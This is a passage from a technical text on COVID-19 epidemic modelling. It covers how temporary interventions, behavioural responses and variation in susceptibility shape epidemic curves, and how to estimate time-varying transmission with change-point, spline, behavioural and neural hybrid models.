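European death counts from spring 2020 look more like the second case. Dye, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *The scale and dynamics of COVID-19 epidemics across Europe*, fitted a flexible curve to weekly deaths in 24 countries. In countries with fewer deaths, the epidemic grew for a shorter time but not more slowly, whereas flattening would require slower growth. The link between growth period and total deaths is partly arithmetic, because both come from the same curve. In a second analysis, of 30 countries, population size and the number of deaths already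 reported at lockdown together accounted for 84% of the variation in total deaths.

### Late and temporary measures

The next table applies a 60% cut to the example city at two different times, either permanently or for 60 days.

| 60% cut in force | Peak in prevalence | Highest prevalence | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Day 120 | 30% | 94% |
| From day 60, permanently | Day 410 | 1.5% | 32% |
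| Days 60–120 | Day 175 | 30% | 94% |
| From day 100, permanently | Day 103 | 9.4% | 50% |
| Days 100–160 | Days 103 and 191 | 11% | 87% |

The early temporary cut delays the epidemic by about 55 days and otherwise changes almost nothing. Only 0.4% of the city has been infected when it ends, so nearly as many people are susceptible as before. The delay may still be valuable if the city uses it to add hospital beds or obtain a vaccine.

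By day 100, about 15% of the city has been infected and 940,000 people are infectious. The cut brings the reproduction number to 3 × 0.4 × 0.85, or 1.02, so prevalence plateaus. It stays within 8% of its starting level for 20 days and is still about 790,000 after 30 days. It then declines slowly as immunity builds up. If the measure ends on day 160, a second peak follows, because 58% of the city is still susceptible and, without the measure, infections grow until that share falls to one third.

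*Analysis of non pharmaceutical interventions with SIR epidemic models* (Rozán, Kuperman and Bouzat, 2026) shows that a single temporary measure in the SIR model can produce only six shapes of epidemic curve. The shape depends on how the susceptible share when the measure starts and when it ends compares with two thresholds, the points where infections stop growing with and without the measure. For an R0 of 3 and a 40% cut in transmission, infections stop growing once 44% of the population have been infected if the measure is in place, and 67% if it is not.

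| Infected when the measure starts | Infected when it ends | Peaks in prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Over 67% | Over 67% | One, before the measure |
| 44–67% | Over 67% | One, on the day it starts |
| 44–67% | Under 67% | One on the day it starts, one after it ends |
| Under 44% | Over 67% | One, during the measure |
| Under 44% | 44–67% | One during the measure, one after it ends |
| Under 44% | Under 44% | One, after it ends |

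An epidemic that peaks before the measure can't peak again after it, because the susceptible share is already below 1/R0. If a real epidemic peaks twice in this way, something outside the model has changed, such as the virus, people's immunity or their behaviour before the measure.

A second wave is always possible after strong measures that start early. If a measure keeps the reproduction number below about 1.65, a cut of more than 45% in the example, the epidemic ends while the measure is in place, before two thirds of the city have been infected. Infections can grow again after the measure is lifted, however long it lasted, if any remain or arrive from elsewhere.

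The best time to start an intervention depends on whether the goal is to minimise the peak or the final size. Rozán and colleagues consider an outbreak with an R0 of 1.8 and a 30% cut in transmission that lasts four infectious periods. Starting when 12% of people are no longer susceptible keeps the peak as low as possible, with two equal peaks of about 6%, and gives a final size of 66%. Waiting until 30% are no longer susceptible reduces the final size to 63% but lets prevalence reach 10.5%. In every case they examined, minimising the peak required an earlier start than minimising the final size.

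They also compared two kinds of measure in a network model in which people have different numbers of contacts. One lowered the risk per contact, as masks do, and the other removed contacts, as a lockdown does. Although both reduced the initial reproduction number by the same factor, the resulting curves differed. Lowering the risk per contact gave a smaller second peak and a smaller final size, while removing contacts gave a lower peak during the measure.

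### Plateaus caused by behaviour

The example above produces a plateau only because a 60% cut on day 100 happens to bring the reproduction number close to 1. People can also keep it near 1 by adjusting their behaviour to the current danger. They become more careful when deaths rise, which reduces infections, and relax when deaths fall, which lets infections rise again.

The rational model that Pant and colleagues fitted to US deaths shows how this works. Writing D for daily deaths, transmission is β0/(1 + ζD). Setting β(t)s = γ gives the level at which deaths stop changing:

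D = (R0 s − 1)/ζ

Suppose 50 deaths a day are enough to halve transmission in the example city, so ζ = 0.02. While nearly everyone is susceptible, deaths settle at about 100 a day. If 0.5% of infections are fatal, there are 20,000 new infections a day, or 0.2% of the city. The depletion of susceptible people then lowers the plateau by only 0.3% a day, so deaths take more than seven months to halve.

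The height of such a plateau depends mainly on how many deaths people tolerate before they change their habits, so it is weak evidence of how close the city is to the end of its epidemic.

The calculation assumes that people react at once. But in the example city, deaths occur about 20 days after infection, so people are responding to the level of infection about three weeks earlier. This delay can make infections overshoot the plateau, fall below it and rise again, producing several waves without any change in policy. If people instead react to cumulative deaths, they never relax, and infections decline after the peak rather than levelling off.

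### Tests that separate the explanations

An antibody survey is the most direct test of depletion because it estimates how many people have been infected, including those never counted as cases. If R0 is 3 and everyone is equally susceptible, depletion alone could explain the peak only if the survey showed that about 67% of people had been infected by then.

*Prevalence of SARS-CoV-2 in Spain (ENE-COVID)* (2020) reports results from a national survey that tested 61,075 people from randomly selected households between 27 April and 11 May 2020. About 5.0% had antibodies, with more than 10% around Madrid and less than 3% in coastal areas. The national figure rose only from 5% to 5.2% over three rounds, according to La Moncloa's *National ENE-COVID Seroprevalence Study concludes that 5% of Spanish population have antibodies* (2020), a government announcement. Few people were catching the virus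 by then, although about 95% of the population had no antibodies.

Errors in the antibody tests can't explain the gap, because 88% to 92% of the 195 participants who had tested positive for the virus itself more than two weeks earlier had antibodies. *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence in Barcelona and Catalonia (Spain) after the 2020 lockdown* gives 11.7% for Barcelona province in July, compared with 7.0% in the national survey, but both are far below two thirds.

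New York City had a much larger first wave. Pathela, Crawley and colleagues (2021), in *Seroprevalence of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, found antibodies in 23.6% of 45,367 adults tested between May and July 2020. The participants were volunteers, and Black residents and people over 65 were under-represented. A separate study at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, gave a figure of about 22%.

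Both figures cover the whole wave, so fewer people had been infected by the peak. Reported cases peaked on 6 April, two weeks after the state closed non-essential businesses, and those people had caught the virus some days earlier. Rosenberg, Tesoriero and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Cumulative incidence and diagnosis of SARS-CoV-2 infection in New York* that just over 2 million adults in the whole state, about one in seven, had been infected by late March.

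The peak condition gives the minimum cut in transmission for each of these shares. If R0 was 3, growth could stop with 5% infected only if transmission had fallen by at least 65%, or with 23.6% infected only if it had fallen by at least 56%. Depletion doesn't explain Spain's peak even if R0 was lower. To peak at 5% infected with constant β, R0 would have to be 1.05, and with the example's γ, infections would then double only about every six months. Deaths in the 24 European countries that Dye and colleagues studied initially doubled every two and a half days.

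We can also use the rate of decline to test whether transmission stayed constant. On average, deaths in those countries grew at a rate of 0.28 per day and later fell at 0.05 per day. Matching both rates in a constant-β SIR model requires an R0 of about 6.5 and an infectious period of 20 days, and more than 99% of people would be infected. Dye and colleagues could not reproduce the slow declines using an SEIR model with biologically plausible parameters. A slow decline is therefore evidence against constant transmission in a uniform population, though it doesn't show what the model lacks.

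Hospital data help to rule out a change in case detection as the cause of a bend in the curve. *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic* (Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues, 2020) fitted a model to hospital admissions, intensive-care occupancy and deaths in New York, without using case counts. The estimated reproduction number still dropped sharply, so the bend was not just an effect of changing detection.

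The end of restrictions provides the last test of what caused a peak. Infections should keep falling if the cause was depletion of susceptible people, but they can grow again if it was reduced contact. In the 30 European countries that Dye and colleagues studied, an index of restrictions peaked at 75% on 12 April 2020 and fell to 50% by 15 July. By then deaths had almost stopped declining, and from June onwards their daily growth rate was often positive.

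### The dispute over variation in susceptibility

The threshold of two thirds assumes that everyone is equally likely to catch the disease. But some people have far more contacts than others, and some may be biologically more susceptible. These people tend to be infected first. Those who remain are harder to infect on average, so Rt falls faster than the susceptible share of the population does.

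Tkachenko and colleagues derive the size of this effect. They give each person a susceptibility α, with an average of 1 across the population. After a cumulative exposure Z, a share e^(−αZ) of the people with that α is still susceptible. If α follows a gamma distribution with variance η, averaging over everyone gives

s = (1 + ηZ)^(−1/η)

and, if transmission is otherwise unchanged,

Rt = R0 s^λ

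The exponent λ, called the immunity factor, is 1 + η if people differ only in susceptibility. It is 1 + 2η if they differ in how many contacts they have, because people with more contacts also infect more people. The epidemic stops growing once a share 1 − R0^(−1/λ) of the population has been infected. The table uses an R0 of 3 and shows what Rt would be if everyone returned to their old behaviour.

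| λ | Infected when growth stops | Rt with 23.6% infected (New York City) | Rt with 5% infected (Spain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 2.29 | 2.85 |
| 2 | 42% | 1.75 | 2.71 |
| 4.5 | 22% | 0.89 | 2.38 |

The same antibody survey can thus support different conclusions depending on λ. In New York, 23.6% is far too low to stop growth if λ = 1 but more than enough if λ = 4.5.

Gomes, Ferreira and colleagues (2020), in *Individual variation in susceptibility or exposure to SARS-CoV-2*, argue that models with too little of this variation overestimate both the size of an unchecked epidemic and the effect of interventions. Such models would underestimate how much an epidemic slows as susceptible people are infected, so fitting them to data would attribute the rest of the slowing to interventions.

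Colombo, Mellor and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory of COVID-19 epidemic in Europe*, applied this argument to deaths in 11 European countries up to 4 May 2020. Allowing for variation improved the fit and the 14-day forecasts, and reduced the estimate of deaths that would have occurred without interventions from 3.2 million to 262,000. They concluded that immunity explained most of the slowing and reversal of the first wave.

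That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed infection fatality ratio, the share of infections that end in death. With a ratio of 0.3%, their average threshold for herd immunity was 15%. The Mount Sinai study estimated the ratio in New York at 0.97%. At that value, the same deaths imply only about a third as many infections, so the threshold would have had to be roughly 5%. The ratio varies with the age of the people infected, so New York's figure may not apply everywhere.

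Spain's data are also hard to reconcile with immunity as the main cause. With an R0 of 3 and 5% of people infected, λ would have to be about 21 for immunity alone to stop growth. Even around Madrid, where 10% had been infected, λ would have to be about 10. Immunity could still have contributed. With λ = 4.5, a 5% infection level lowers Rt by about a fifth, which would noticeably slow an epidemic if restrictions had already brought Rt close to 1.

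Other models fall between the two positions. In *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020) included differences in age and social activity and obtained a herd immunity threshold of about 40%. They warned that infections would return if governments lifted very strict measures too quickly. In *‘Dark matter’, second waves and epidemiological modelling*, Friston, Costello and Pillay (2020) compared models of cases and deaths in ten countries and found that both lockdown and immunity had reduced transmission.

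Tkachenko and colleagues accept that variation mattered but reject the claim that the first wave produced lasting herd immunity. They distinguish permanent differences, such as a job with many contacts, from temporary ones, such as a busy fortnight. Both kinds speed up the depletion of susceptible people during a fast wave, since those who are socially active at the time are infected first. But when people who had been staying at home become active, the population's protection fades even if nobody loses their own immunity.

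They used the New York data to estimate λ at 4.5 during the first wave, and studies of contact networks to put its long-term value at about 2. With an R0 of 3, the city would have passed the temporary threshold of 22% but remained far below the lasting one of 42%.

The λ estimate of 4.5 may partly reflect changes in behaviour. It comes from a period when the stay-at-home order was in force, and if people became more careful as infections accumulated, the effect of their caution would be counted as immunity. Correcting for mobility data lowered λ only to 4.1, but such data don't capture masks or distance between people. A comparison across US states gave a λ of 5.3, but the same regression implied that a state with no infections would have had a reproduction number 46% below its starting value, which leaves a large role for changes in behaviour.

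The epidemic curve depends on the product (1 − c)s^λ, which makes c and λ hard to estimate separately. During a first wave, c rises while s falls, and a larger λ can compensate for a smaller c. In *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling*, Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023) describe the effect of variable susceptibility as almost impossible to measure, and show that in a model it is equivalent to making a fraction of the population immune from the start. Bergström and colleagues found that prior immunity is itself hard to estimate from case counts, so a better fit can't settle the dispute.

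Later waves provided stronger evidence. In October 2020, *A brief appraisal of the COVID-19 pandemic in Portugal* (Gomes, 2020) estimated that Portugal was reaching herd immunity with 10–20% of the population infected. Gomes wrote that if monitoring confirmed this, the pandemic was ending in Europe. But Portugal's deadliest wave came in January 2021.

New York City also had a second wave that winter. The journal version of *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic* includes a scenario in which the city lifted all restrictions on 15 June 2020. The model projected about 35,000 further deaths with λ = 1 and no second wave with λ = 5. The winter wave is evidence against a λ that stays near 5, but it doesn't show whether protection had faded, as Tkachenko and colleagues expected, or whether behaviour had slowed the spring epidemic more than they estimated.

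Manaus, in Brazil, is a less clear case. Agência FAPESP, a Brazilian science news service, reported that Gomes was among the experts who concluded that the city had reached herd immunity in mid-2020. A severe second wave followed in January 2021. But The BMJ reported that a new variant, P.1, had appeared there and might spread more easily and escape existing antibodies. Either change would raise Rt, so the wave doesn't prove that the earlier threshold was wrong for the original virus.

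These waves ruled out the prediction that the pandemic would end once 10–20% of people were infected, but they did not rule out variation between people. In a 2022 version of their paper, Gomes and colleagues fitted a model to deaths in England and Scotland, estimating variation and the effects of interventions together. Their estimates were similar whether the data covered one wave or two, and agreed with estimates from contact surveys. The agreement with contact surveys is better support for variation than a close fit to a single wave, because the surveys measure differences between people without relying on the epidemic curve.

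## Fitting a transmission rate that changes

When a constant β can't describe a series, an analyst can replace it with a function of time, β(t), and keep the rest of the SIR model. The difficulty is that such a function can fit almost anything. Once the analyst has set γ and the starting number of infectious people, new infections determine β on every day:

β(t) = new infections on day t × N/(S × I)

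Any curve of new infections therefore corresponds to some β(t), even if a change in testing caused its bends. A close fit is no evidence that transmission changed as estimated, and the estimate depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about the shape of β(t). The analyst might assume that β(t) shifts abruptly a few times, follows a smooth curve, responds to the epidemic itself, or takes whatever form a neural network finds in the data.

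### Change points

The simplest assumption is that β moves from one level, β1, to another, β2, at a change point t1. If the move takes d days, then

β(t) = β1 before t1

β(t) = β1 + (β2 − β1)(t − t1)/d for the next d days

β(t) = β2 afterwards

The analyst estimates the date, size and duration of the change together with the other parameters.

With the 60% cut in transmission on day 60 and a ten-day reporting delay, the example city's daily reports drop from about 230 to about 93 on day 70, then grow by 1.4% a day instead of 15%. The drop gives the ratio β2/β1, and the later growth rate gives β2 − γ. A sudden 60% fall in testing would cause the same drop, but reports would then grow by 15% a day again. Distinguishing a cut in transmission from a fall in testing takes another week or two of reports.

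The duration of a change is harder to estimate. A ramp from day 55 to day 65 leaves the same number of people infectious from day 65 onwards as a step on day 60, because the total growth over those ten days is equal. Only reports of infections during the ramp differ, and variable delays blur the difference. Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring change points in the COVID-19 spreading reveals the effectiveness of interventions*, simulated ramps of 1, 7 and 14 days centred on the same date and got fairly similar case numbers. A fit therefore estimates the midpoint of a change better than its beginning.

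The estimated date of the change also depends on the assumed reporting delay. A bend in the reports on day 70 could come from a change on day 60 with a 10-day delay, or a change on day 57 with a 13-day delay. More case counts can't separate these possibilities, because an error in the delay only shifts the infection curve in time. The delay has to come from other data, such as records of when patients fell ill.

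### Germany in spring 2020

Germany introduced its first measures in three steps, cancelling large events around 9 March 2020, closing schools, childcare and many shops on 16 March, and banning most gatherings on 23 March. Dehning and colleagues fitted an SIR model with three change points to reported cases up to 21 April, using Bayesian methods and a correction for the weekly reporting cycle. The table compares their priors, expressed as 95% ranges, with the estimates.

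| Parameter | Prior (95% range) | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| β at the start | 0.40 (0.15–1.07) | 0.43 (0.35–0.51) |
| β after the first change | 0.20 (0.08–0.53) | 0.25 (0.20–0.30) |
| β after the second change | 0.13 (0.05–0.33) | 0.15 (0.12–0.20) |
| β after the third change | 0.06 (0.02–0.17) | 0.09 (0.06–0.13) |
| Date of the first change | 9 March (3–15 March) | 6 March (2–9 March) |
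| Date of the second change | 16 March (14–18 March) | 15 March (13–17 March) |
| Date of the third change | 23 March (21–25 March) | 23 March (20–25 March) |
| γ | 0.13 (0.08–0.19) | 0.13 (0.09–0.18) |
| Delay from infection to report | 8 days (5.4–11.8) | 11.4 days |

The priors on β were centered on each set of measures cutting transmission by roughly half, but they were wide enough to allow much larger or smaller changes. The estimates of β are much more precise than the priors, so the data were informative about β. The estimate of γ hardly differs from its prior. The growth rate fell from 0.30 per day to 0.12, then 0.02, then −0.03.

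The close match between the estimated dates and the measures is weaker evidence than it appears, because the priors for the second and third dates had a standard deviation of only one day and the estimates are no more precise. Since the case counts determine only the sum of date and delay, fixing the dates near the official ones also fixed the delay. The estimated delay of 11.4 days is near the top of its prior range. A prior that allowed earlier dates would have allowed a longer delay with an equally good fit.

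Dehning and colleagues say that their interpretation depends crucially on an accurate delay. They repeated the fit with wider priors on the delay and on the dates, and the growth rates moved by no more than 0.01. But shifting the infection curve in time doesn't alter its growth rates, so this check supports the sizes of the changes rather than their dates.

They chose the number of change points by leave-one-out cross-validation, which measures how well a model predicts each day's count from the others. Lower scores are better:

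| Change points | Score | Successive growth rates per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 927 ± 9 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 819 ± 16 | 0.21, −0.03 |
| 2 | 796 ± 17 | 0.30, 0.11, −0.03 |
| 3 | 787 ± 17 | 0.30, 0.12, 0.02, −0.03 |

Models with fewer than two change points fit clearly worse, but the scores for models with two and three differ by less than one standard error. The choice between two and three matters because Dehning and colleagues concluded that only the third set of measures turned growth into decline. In the model with two change points, the move to decline begins in mid-March and takes longer.

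Wieland (2020), in *Change points in the spread of COVID-19*, disputed that conclusion using official German records, which gave the date of first symptoms for 70% of 193,467 cases. For the rest, Wieland estimated the time from symptoms to report with a regression on age, gender, county, weekday and calendar time. Subtracting a further five days for incubation gave an infection date for each case. A program then searched for the dates that best divided the logarithm of daily infections into straight segments:

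| Period | Growth rate per day |
|---|---|
| 15 February – 8 March | 0.229 |
| 9–24 March | −0.013 |
| 25 March – 19 April | −0.054 |
| From 20 April | −0.030 |

In this reconstruction, infections stopped growing about a week before schools closed and two weeks before the contact ban. Wieland points out that assuming too short a delay dates infections, and any change in their growth, too late. An analyst might then credit a measure with a change that came before it.

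The average delays were nearly the same, however. In the records, the mean time from symptoms to report was 6.7 days, or 11.7 days including incubation, compared with 11.4 days in the SIR model. The delays from symptoms to report varied widely, with 95% between 0 and 21 days, and differed by place, age and date. Unlike a single shift of the whole curve, Wieland's case-by-case dates account for much of this variation.

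Part of the disagreement comes from what the two analyses measured. Each time β falls, new infections drop at once, even if they then resume growing. The median estimates of Dehning and colleagues, with each change taking three days, imply that daily infections peaked around 15 March and were 18% lower by 23 March. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of daily infections for 9–24 March rises by only 2% a day. If all three change points are moved two days earlier, the line falls by about 1.5% a day, close to Wieland's result. An error of two days in the delay could therefore turn growth into decline over this period.

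A single slope for 9–24 March also hides changes within that period. Wieland calculated a reproduction number by dividing the infections in each four-day period by those in the previous four days. It fell by about 10% a day from 3 to 19 March and then stayed below 1, with few exceptions. This looks more like a gradual decline than a single break on 8 March.

Neither model allowed the share of infections detected to change, so changes in testing make both analyses less certain. German laboratories carried out 127,457 tests in the week of 9 March and 348,619 in the following week, after which the number changed little. With an average delay of 11.7 days from infection to report, cases reported in that second week were mostly infections from about 4–10 March. If detection had risen in proportion to testing, the increase would have added 0.14 per day to the apparent growth rate for about a week,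 and its end would have looked like a drop in transmission around 8 March. Wieland argues that with constant testing the decline would have been stronger. That may be true of the later counts, but the timing of the first break remains doubtful.

### Official and effective dates

The date a measure becomes law is often a poor guide to when people changed their behaviour. In Germany, other respiratory infections fell abruptly in early March, which Wieland suggests could reflect voluntary caution. In Osaka, the governor asked residents in late March 2020 to avoid weekend socialising, bars and nightclubs, according to *Assessing Interventions against Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) in Osaka, Japan*. Japan's government did not declare a state of emergency until 7 April. A model with a single change point on 7 April would include any earlier response to the governor's request in the pre-intervention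 period.

Even the official date can depend on how researchers code it. *Effect of specific non-pharmaceutical intervention policies on SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, a study of US counties, used the earliest school closure among the districts in each county. If a closure was announced during a school holiday, the study used the last day on which schools had been in session. That date is reasonable for measuring when pupils stopped meeting, but it can be a week or more before the announcement.

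A measure can also take time to have its full effect. *Onset of effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 infection rates* (Nader, Zeilinger and colleagues, 2021) therefore relates infection rates in 176 countries to how long each measure had been in place, not just to whether it was in force.

In a change-point model, it is safer to centre the prior for the change date on the official date, with a standard deviation of about a week, and to take the delay from patient records. The analyst should then repeat the fit with delays two or three days longer and shorter. If the estimated change moves from one side of the official date to the other, the data can't show whether transmission changed before or after that date.

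### Smooth transmission rates

If transmission drifted, or nobody knows when it changed, an analyst can estimate a smooth curve instead. Pang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Time-varying reproduction number estimation*, do this with a generalized additive model, a regression that can include flexible curves:

ln(expected cases on day t) = c + weekday effect + s(t)

The curve s(t) is a spline, made of short polynomial pieces that join at points called knots. A penalty on roughness stops it from following every fluctuation in the counts. The curve's slope s′(t) is the growth rate on day t, with the weekly reporting cycle removed.

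While nearly everyone is susceptible and growth is fairly steady, the formulas that convert an early growth rate into R0 also convert s′(t) into Rt. A fuller calculation first works out how many people are infectious. If m(u) is the smoothed number of new infections on day u, then

I(t) = I(0)e^(−γt) + ∫ m(u)e^(−γ(t − u)) du, from u = 0 to t

Putting m(t) and I(t) into the formula at the start of this section gives β(t). An error in I(0) affects β(t) for only about one generation interval. Constant under-reporting cancels out except in S, which the analyst must calculate from the true number of infections.

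Pang and colleagues tested the method on simulated outbreaks in which an intervention suddenly halved transmission. One simulation treated each of 10,000 care homes as an individual that could have repeated outbreaks lasting 25 days on average. The estimated reproduction number began to fall up to 25 days before the intervention and settled up to 25 days after it. Moving the intervention six months earlier or later didn't change the length of this transition.

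In an SEIR epidemic among 100,000 people, with a latent period of three days and an infectious period of five, the transition in the estimate extended from about eight days before the intervention to about eight days after it. The estimate adjusted faster when the intervention came before the peak in cases. In both models, the transition lasted about one generation interval on each side of the intervention.

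The example city has a generation interval of 14 days, so a similar smooth estimate would begin to fall around day 46, even though β changes on day 60. Someone who dated the change to the start of the fall would conclude that people reacted two weeks before the closure. Smooth estimates are therefore poorly suited to disputes like the German one, in which the competing dates are only a week or two apart.

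Closer knots reduce the blurring but let the curve follow noise. Pang and colleagues spaced them one generation interval apart for the care homes and two apart for the SEIR epidemic. In the care-home simulation, more knots produced larger false bumps on either side of the intervention.

Detecting a change promptly is even harder, because a spline has no later data to constrain its end. To imitate real-time use, Pang and colleagues fitted the SEIR epidemic up to the day of the intervention, then with 2, 6, 10, 14 and 22 more days of data. Uncertainty was greatest at the ends of the series, and they advise caution with the most recent estimates. In the example city, the generation interval is 14 days and the reporting delay is 10 days, so estimates for roughly the last 24 days are provisional.

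In *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters*, Goldwasser (2026) proposes controlling the smoothness of the estimates for the latest days separately from the rest of the curve. The method, ConvRt, also models the delay between infection and report. EpiEstim normally treats reported cases as new infections, so its estimates lag behind changes in transmission, which matters most around an intervention. EpiNow2, another widely used program, models the delay but takes much longer to run. In tests on COVID-19 and influenza data, ConvRt gave similar estimates to leading methods with a fraction of the computation.

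Some programs estimate a different quantity, the case reproduction number, which is the average number of people that someone infected on day t goes on to infect. Goldwasser notes that it falls before an intervention, because people infected beforehand are still infectious when the intervention begins. In the example city, it has already fallen to 2.1 for people infected on day 50, ten days before the closure. The SIR model's Rt stays at 3 until day 60. Goldwasser shows that this Rt is the same as the "instantaneous" reproduction number if everyone mixes evenly. The instantaneous version is therefore the better choice for finding the date of a change.

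Intervals around a smooth estimate of the transmission rate are usually too narrow. Pang and colleagues' intervals account for uncertainty in the spline but not in the latent or infectious period. A change in ascertainment could also shift the whole estimate.

### Transmission that responds to the epidemic

Change points and smooth curves describe past transmission but don't predict what people will do next. Behavioural models, such as those Pant and colleagues fitted to US deaths, add a rule for how people will behave. Their models assumed that people respond immediately to a change in risk, but people take time to notice one.

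In *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024) tested how much data such a model needs. Their SEIRb model (b for behaviour) has three unknown parameters: the initial transmission rate, people's sensitivity to deaths, and the time they take to perceive a change in deaths. They simulated 100 epidemics with this model, adding random variation to transmission, then tried to recover the parameters.

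The nine experiments combined three approaches with 60, 120 or 365 days of data. The first approach fitted SEIRb to daily deaths, the second fitted an ordinary SEIR model to the same deaths, and the third fitted SEIRb to both deaths and the contact rate. Each fitted model forecast deaths for the next 365 days. The table shows each forecast's error relative to that of SEIRb fitted to 60 days of deaths alone.

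| Data | SEIR | SEIRb | SEIRb with contact data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 11% lower | Baseline | 8% lower |
| 120 days | 93% higher | 36% lower | 79% lower |
| 365 days | 36% lower | 82% lower | 82% lower |

At 60 days, the ordinary SEIR model's forecast was 11% better than that of SEIRb, the model that had generated the data, but both were poor. People had barely begun to respond, so the deaths contained little information about SEIRb's two behavioural parameters, and estimating them mostly added error. SEIR estimated only the transmission rate, and its estimate was closer to the true value than SEIRb's.

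By 120 days the first wave had passed, and the SEIR error was three times that of SEIRb. The simulated epidemics rose and fell repeatedly, but SEIR could produce only one wave, which was too large. More data made the SEIR estimates of the transmission rate more precise but moved them further from the true value. Even with a full year of data, SEIR forecast no better than SEIRb had with 120 days.

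Contact data helped most around the end of the first wave, because they showed directly how people were responding. At 60 days they improved the estimates of the behavioural parameters, but the estimates were still far from the true values. By 365 days, data on deaths alone were enough. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan also found that a small sample of contact data from the first wave improved the estimates considerably, so an occasional survey may be worthwhile even if daily measurements are impossible.

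They still needed data from a full wave when they varied the perception delay from 20 to 200 days, because a longer delay also lengthened the first wave. An analyst working with real data would probably need more than that, because the simulations had no errors in the recorded deaths or contacts and the fitted SEIRb model had exactly the right structure.

People may also respond to more than one signal. In *Multivariable Behavioral Change Modeling of Epidemics in the Presence of Undetected Infections*, transmission is β0(1 − a), where the "alarm" a depends on both reported cases and deaths:

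a = 1 − (1 − x/N)^(1/k), with x = wC + (1 − w)D

C and D are average daily cases and deaths over the past 30 days, k controls how strongly people respond, and w is the weight on cases. The study fitted the model to the first two COVID-19 waves in Miami and Montréal. In the first wave, w was 0.88 in Miami and 0.94 in Montréal. In Miami's second wave, w was close to zero, so the estimated response depended mainly on deaths. Cases there rose quickly while deaths stayed fairly stable until mid-July, and cases began to fall only after deaths started to climb.

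With 50 reported cases for every death, a w of 0.5 weights cases and deaths equally, but cases supply 98% of x. Deaths have a large effect only when w is near zero, which may be why simulated epidemics with w = 0.5 looked much like those with w = 0.85. For Montréal's second wave, the estimate of w was 0.46 with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.97, so the data provided almost no information about which signal mattered.

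The Miami result is also less certain than its narrow interval suggests. Adding deaths to the alarm greatly improved the model's statistical score for the second wave, but the larger of the two models, which tracked hospital patients and deaths, did not reproduce the observed case curve when run forwards. A simple SIR model with an alarm based only on cases matched that curve best. Deaths follow cases by several weeks, so a response to deaths can look like a delayed response to cases.

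Including some behavioural response mattered more for estimating early transmission than choosing the right signal. The behavioural models gave an initial reproduction number between 2 and 3 in both cities, while the models without behaviour gave a constant value of 1.1 to 1.2.

### Neural networks combined with epidemic equations

In hybrid models, a neural network estimates how the rates change, and epidemic equations turn those rates into infections. In principle, the network can find patterns that the analyst hasn't specified, while the equations prevent impossible results such as more infections than people.

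Many combinations of neural networks and mechanistic models forecast poorly. In *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, Su, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained several on the first fifth of a simulated SIR epidemic. Networks that learned the rates of change directly fitted the training period almost exactly but forecast the rest badly, even when the data included all three groups. Penalising departures from the SIR equations solved this for a simple epidemic, but failed when immunity could fade and the data included only the number infectious. Building the equations into the model worked on simulated data of that kind but not on real influenza data with several waves.

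EpiNode first separates the infection series into a slow trend, a seasonal cycle and short-term fluctuations. Neural networks use these components to estimate rates of transmission, recovery and loss of immunity for each date, and the epidemic equations use those rates to produce the forecast. In its developers' tests, EpiNode had the lowest forecast error on all five data sets, four simulated and one of real influenza, with errors 21–63% below those of the next-best model.

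EpiNode was less successful at estimating transmission itself. On simulated data with seasonal changes in β, it got the direction of change right at 66.7% of time steps, even with the complete series rather than only the early part. The next-best model scored 59.8%, two others scored 33% and 18%, and guessing would give 50%. For the recovery rate, EpiNode did no better than chance, at 50.6%.

These results are consistent with the trade-off between β and γ, which are even harder to estimate separately when both can change daily. EpiNode also assumes that nobody is immune at the start, which is unrealistic for seasonal influenza and would distort the estimated level of β. A good forecast from a hybrid model is therefore weak evidence that its transmission rate is right. The present version of EpiNode doesn't estimate uncertainty or include interventions, and the first weeks of a new outbreak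 contain no seasonal cycle for it to learn.

### Choosing a model

The choice depends on how much of the change the data already show and on what the estimate is for.

| Available data | Purpose | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Only infections from before the change | Estimate early growth or R0 | Constant β |
| At least a week of reports after the effect appears, and a plausible date | Estimate the size of the change | One change point, with γ and the delay from outside data |
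| Several months, with no clear date | Track transmission | Smooth β(t), treating the latest estimates as provisional |
| A complete first wave, preferably with contact data | Project further waves | Behavioural model |
| Several seasons | Forecast a recurring epidemic | Hybrid model, if it outperforms simpler ones on held-out data |

In Germany, analysts had to wait 17 to 19 days after each change to get a week of reports affected by it. Dehning and colleagues fitted one change point using reports up to 25 March, two using reports up to 1 April, and three using reports up to 9 April. An analyst with less than a week of affected reports can show what different values of β would imply, but can't yet estimate which is right.

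The analyst should add further change points one at a time, and keep each only if it improves the cross-validation score by clearly more than the standard error. When two types of model are feasible, fitting both is worthwhile. If they give clearly different values of β for the same dates, the difference comes from their assumptions about how β changes over time, and the analyst should report both values rather than only the one with the narrower interval.

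## Estimating what an intervention did

A fitted change in β shows how far transmission fell and roughly when. The effect of an intervention is the difference between the epidemic that happened and the unobserved one that would have happened without it. Suppose people in the example city become frightened and cut transmission by 30% on day 57, three days before the closure. After the closure, transmission settles at 60% below its original level. A model with one change point gives a drop of about 60%. If that caution would have lasted without the closure, the closure lowered transmission from 70% to 40% of the original level, a cut of 43%. If people would have grown even more cautious without the closure, its effect was smaller.

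### When infections trigger the intervention

Governments usually act because cases are rising, so places with strict measures tend to have worse epidemics to begin with. Comparing them directly with places that did nothing can therefore make a useful measure look harmful. Zhang and Crawford (2025), in *Time-varying confounding in epidemic intervention evaluations*, explain why ordinary statistical adjustment has difficulty correcting this bias. Infections this week affect both next week's policy and next week's infections, but they also result from last week's policy.

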